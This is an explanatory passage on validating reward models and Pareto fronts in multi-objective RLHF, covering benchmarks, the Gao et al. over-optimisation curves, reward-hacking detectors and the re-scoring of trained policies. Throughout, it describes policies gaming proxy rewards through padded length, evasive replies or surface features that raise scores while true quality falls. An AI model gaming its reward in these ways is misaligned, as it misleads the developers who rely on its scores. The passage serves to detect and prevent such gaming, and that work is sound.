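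Some benchmarks include tests of this kind. For part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instructed language models to insert subtle factual errors into their responses. Another part asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers. The top reward model in their results scored 84.6 on factual errors and 81.2 on the questions with several good answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a newer benchmark called Long-form RewardBench tests whether a response's length or the position of an error affects the verdict.

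People need to check the edits, because a change of form can also change the substance, as when bullet points may make a recipe easier to follow. The bigger limitation is that a team can test only for errors it has thought of, on responses that look fairly ordinary. A reward that passes every test may still give high scores to strange text that appears only late in training.

### Agreement between the rewards

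The last low-compute test before training is to count how often two rewards rank pairs of the starting model's responses in the same order, as Lee and colleagues did for helpfulness and harmlessness. This shows which axes are likely to conflict.

Low agreement may come from flaws in the scores rather than a real conflict between the objectives, so the team should repeat the calculation within groups of similar responses or prompts. If the disagreement mostly disappears among responses of similar length, length probably causes it. If it is just as strong on harmless prompts as on dangerous ones, the team should examine the harmlessness reward more closely.

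High agreement alone isn't reassuring either, because both rewards may favour the same spurious feature. If that feature is as rare at the start of training as the padded answer was, a small sample might not include it. Short trial runs on each reward separately, like those used to choose an anchor for the gated reward, can reveal such behaviour.

### Separate curves during training

During training, the team should plot each reward and the response length separately against KL divergence for every setting of the preference weights. The combined reward can rise while an important part of it falls, as accuracy did in the mathematics run with format and length rewards. But these curves can't reveal errors in the rewards themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, describes relying on the training reward model alone as "evaluating the optimizer with the proxy it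 was trained to exploit". It recommends adding checks such as human preferences, other reward models and factual tests.

The warning sign is an independent score that falls while the training reward keeps rising. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues checked for this by splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They used the first model to train the policy and the second to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second. This method can find errors peculiar to one reward model, but not a preference that runs through both halves of the data, such as annotators' tendency to reward evasive replies.

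Automatic detectors can help a team watch many runs at once. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tests six detectors on games, simulated robots and other artificial environments. One raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward falls by more than 0.5. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined detectors found 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

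A smaller share of alarms would be correct where hacking is rarer. For instance, if hacking made up 20% of those episodes, the same detectors would be right in only about 23% of their alarms in a setting where it made up 2%. For another 13,091 episodes without expert labels, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it, which they acknowledge is circular. Some detectors also need the true reward as an input, which a simulator can supply but nobody has for helpfulness or humour.

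### Gao and colleagues' simulation

Collecting human ratings throughout a training run is expensive, so researchers have studied over-optimisation with simulated humans. In the best-known example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models from the GPT-3 series. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and ranked 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the true result with the gold model.

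They used both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the benefit of moving away from the starting policy, and $\beta$ measures how fast the proxy's errors use up that benefit. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

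$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}.$$

For example, with $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak occurs when the proxy chooses from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from 60,000 would lower the gold reward to about 1.16, even though the chosen responses would have higher proxy scores.

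Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold right at the start of training, because its slope there would be infinite.

Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one improved less. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar improvement. A team can therefore use KL divergence to compare stages of one run, but a fixed KL limit doesn't allow the same amount of optimization under different algorithms. In this experiment, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early,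 though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

### Noise and systematic error

The shape of the curve also says something about the cause. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with an average of zero, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + (x - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

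The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a better response on average, though by less than the score suggests. This kind of noise can slow the rise of the gold reward but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a pattern such as "longer is better" may no longer hold. An independent score that starts to fall is therefore more worrying than one that rises slowly.

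To check a whole front, the team needs one such curve for each setting of the preference weights, because a policy trained mostly on one reward may be well past its peak before a balanced policy reaches its own. If the team saves checkpoints of every policy, it can use earlier ones for the damaged end of the front without retraining the rest.

The team can also collect fresh labels during training and update the reward model. If it does this in $k$ equal stages, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances from each stage can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction. New labels won't help if the annotators make the same mistake every time.

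A gold-model simulation can't measure annotator error, because its labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want.

### Later tests of the simulation

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out labels resist over-optimisation equally well. Results from Wen and colleagues and from Lai and colleagues are evidence against assuming the same of reward models with equal accuracy. Lambert notes that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

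In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) wrote proxies by hand and checked which ones could raise the score from a public gold model, StarlingRM-34B, throughout training. They call this reverse reward engineering because a proxy that succeeds gives some idea of what the gold model rewards.

The first proxy was the word count divided by 100. The gold reward improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps, then fell steadily while the proxy kept rising. An earlier study had found length to be an effective reward, but it trained for at most 400 steps, and a run that short can end before the gold reward starts to fall.

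The final version treats two kinds of question differently:

$$r = \begin{cases} L \cdot N \cdot Q & \text{for open-ended questions,} \\ N \cdot f(A) & \text{for questions with a definite answer.} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the length score, $N$ is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, $Q$ is the response's relevance to the question, and $A$ is its similarity to a reference answer. The function $f$ puts $A$ on the same scale as $L$. With this proxy, the gold reward rose throughout training on both datasets.

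The experiment also suggests a risk in using such a gold model to validate a front. If long, relevant and unrepetitive text is enough to raise the gold model's score for thousands of steps, the model may give a high score to a policy that has learned little else. A team can use the same method to test a scorer before relying on it.

### Re-scoring the finished policies

After training, the team should re-score every policy, including those not on the proxy front. A distorted reward may have made a good policy look dominated, and re-scoring only the policies on the front would miss it.

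All the policies should answer the same fresh prompts, because absolute reward scores vary a lot between prompt sets. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model, the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave high positive scores on average to both the chosen and the rejected responses in one dataset, and negative scores to both in HH-RLHF. If two policies answered different prompts, the difference between their scores could come entirely from the prompts.

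The scorers must also be independent of training. Rufus-Air was trained with that same Skywork reward model plus a length penalty, so Skywork can't serve as a held-out scorer for it. As more developers train on popular public reward models, fewer of those models remain suitable for checking the results.

Human raters should compare pairs of responses without knowing which policies or preference weights produced them. The team should randomise the order of the responses and ask about one objective at a time, so that a pleasant style doesn't raise the ratings on every objective. Pairwise comparisons can test for dominance without numerical scores. If raters prefer one policy to another on both humour and helpfulness, it dominates in their judgement.

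Comparing policies reliably takes many human judgements. If raters truly prefer one policy 55% of the time, a team needs about 780 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the neighbouring pairs among five policies on two objectives would take about 6,200. Automatic scorers can cover every policy, so human raters can focus on the most important comparisons, such as those at the ends of the front.

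### Luck in the reported points

Fresh prompts matter because people tend to report the policies that scored best, and some of those scored well by luck. Suppose a team saves ten equally good versions of a policy and measures each with an independent error of about 0.02. The version with the highest score will appear about 0.03 better than it is.

The formula for noise gives the expected correction. If a group of policies has true scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the fraction in the formula is 0.8. A policy that scores 0.70 then has an expected true score of 0.66.

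Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment is an ordinary example of this selection. For each reward model, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a range of training settings. This is a reasonable way to show what each reward can achieve, but the highest scores are probably somewhat inflated.

A front is especially prone to this bias because it keeps only the policies with non-dominated scores. Training more policies gives more chances of a lucky score, so hypervolume tends to rise even if none of the new policies is better. Methods that produce fronts with different numbers of points therefore need to be compared on prompts that weren't used to select those points.

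To separate luck from misspecification, the team can first score the selected policies on fresh prompts with the original rewards. Any drop from the reported scores comes from luck or from overfitting to the old prompts. The team can then score the same responses with held-out scorers. If the ranking changes, the two sets of scorers use different criteria for a good response.

### A worked example

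Suppose a team trains five policies with increasing weight on the second reward, then re-scores them on fresh prompts. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Proxy scores | Re-scored values | On the re-scored front |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.30 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.65 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.60 | No |
| 5 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.50 | No |

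No policy dominates another on the proxy scores. After re-scoring, policy 3 dominates policies 4 and 5. From policy 3 to policy 5, the second proxy score rises from 0.70 to 0.95, but the re-scored value falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The extra weight on the second reward appears to have made both qualities worse.

The hypervolumes, measured from the origin, are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{proxy: } & 0.2(0.95) + 0.2(0.85) + 0.2(0.70) + 0.2(0.50) + 0.1(0.20) = 0.62, \\ \text{re-scored: } & 0.6(0.65) + 0.15(0.55) + 0.1(0.30) \approx 0.50. \end{aligned}$$

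The change in dominance is stronger evidence than the fall in hypervolume. If a stricter scorer simply lowered every value by 10%, hypervolume would also fall to about 0.50, but all five policies would stay on the front. Stretching or shrinking an axis never changes which policies dominate others, so the team should check dominance first.

The comparison should also allow for measurement error. With 400 prompts, each re-scored value might have a standard error of 0.02. Policy 3 leads policy 5 by 0.15 on the second axis, which is more than five times the standard error of the difference. It leads policy 4 by only 0.05, or 1.8 standard errors, so policy 4 might still belong on the front. With 1,600 prompts, the same lead would be about 3.5 standard errors.

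The next step is to read policy 5's responses and look for what the second proxy rewards. If the responses are refusals or short casual remarks, the team can edit them to confirm the problem, then correct the reward. If nothing looks wrong, the new scorer may be wrong instead.

### When the validator is also a proxy

The main objection to re-scoring is that the validator, whether a reward model, a language model or a human rater, is also a proxy for what the designers want. When its scores conflict with the training reward, at least one of the two is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

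A validator may share the training reward's errors if both learned from the same data. Kim and Seo compared three public reward models, OpenAssistant, SteamSHP-XL and UltraRM-13B. These differ in size and base model, but all three trained partly on data from HH-RLHF, so one could easily give high scores to a habit that a policy had learned from another. The tests before the GPT-4o release had the same weakness because they relied heavily on user approval. The experiments with ensembles showed that combining several scorers doesn't solve this problem.

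Held-out scorers can also blend the objectives. Suppose the scorers are $v_1 = 0.8r_1 + 0.2r_2$ and $v_2 = 0.3r_1 + 0.7r_2$. A policy with true scores of (0.9, 0.4) gets (0.80, 0.55), and one with true scores of (0.3, 0.5) gets (0.34, 0.44). The first appears to dominate the second, although the second is better on $r_2$. Re-scoring can therefore remove an extreme policy that belongs on the front.

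The scores in this example still show that the second policy doesn't dominate the first. If the second were at least as good on both true objectives, no scorer that gives those objectives only non-negative weights could score the first higher. This inference fails if a validator rewards a spurious feature or penalises one of the objectives, so validators need the same stress tests as training rewards.

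Language-model judges differ widely on such tests. In Lai and colleagues' results for HelpSteer3, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering gave an unsound reason for 11.7% of its correct choices, the chat version for 20.5%, and the smaller GPT-OSS-120B for 37.9%. All three were 76% to 78% accurate, so a team choosing a judge by accuracy alone would hardly see a difference.

### What agreement between validators establishes

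Agreement among validators is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three validators each judge a pair of policies correctly 80% of the time, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias misleads all three in 10% of cases, and they remain independent and 80% accurate in the rest, a unanimous verdict is right about 81% of the time.

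Agreement between validators is more convincing when they have known biases in opposite directions. If a scorer biased toward long responses and one biased toward short responses both rate policy 3 above policy 5, a length bias can't explain both results. A team can plan for this by combining, for example, a reward model, a fact-checking program, and human experts. The combination can rule out particular explanations for a result, but not a bias that all the validators share and nobody has considered.

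Validation results also depend on who rates the responses. Kim and Seo cite research in which crowdworkers often judged responses by surface properties such as conciseness, while experts paid more attention to accuracy and completeness. A team that uses both should report each group's ratings separately.

Some disagreement reflects differences in taste, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises existing reward-model benchmarks for overlooking them. Re-scoring the front separately for each group of raters can show whether taste explains a result. If policy 5 falls off every group's front, differences in taste can't explain its failure. If it stays on one group's front, it may be a good choice for those users.
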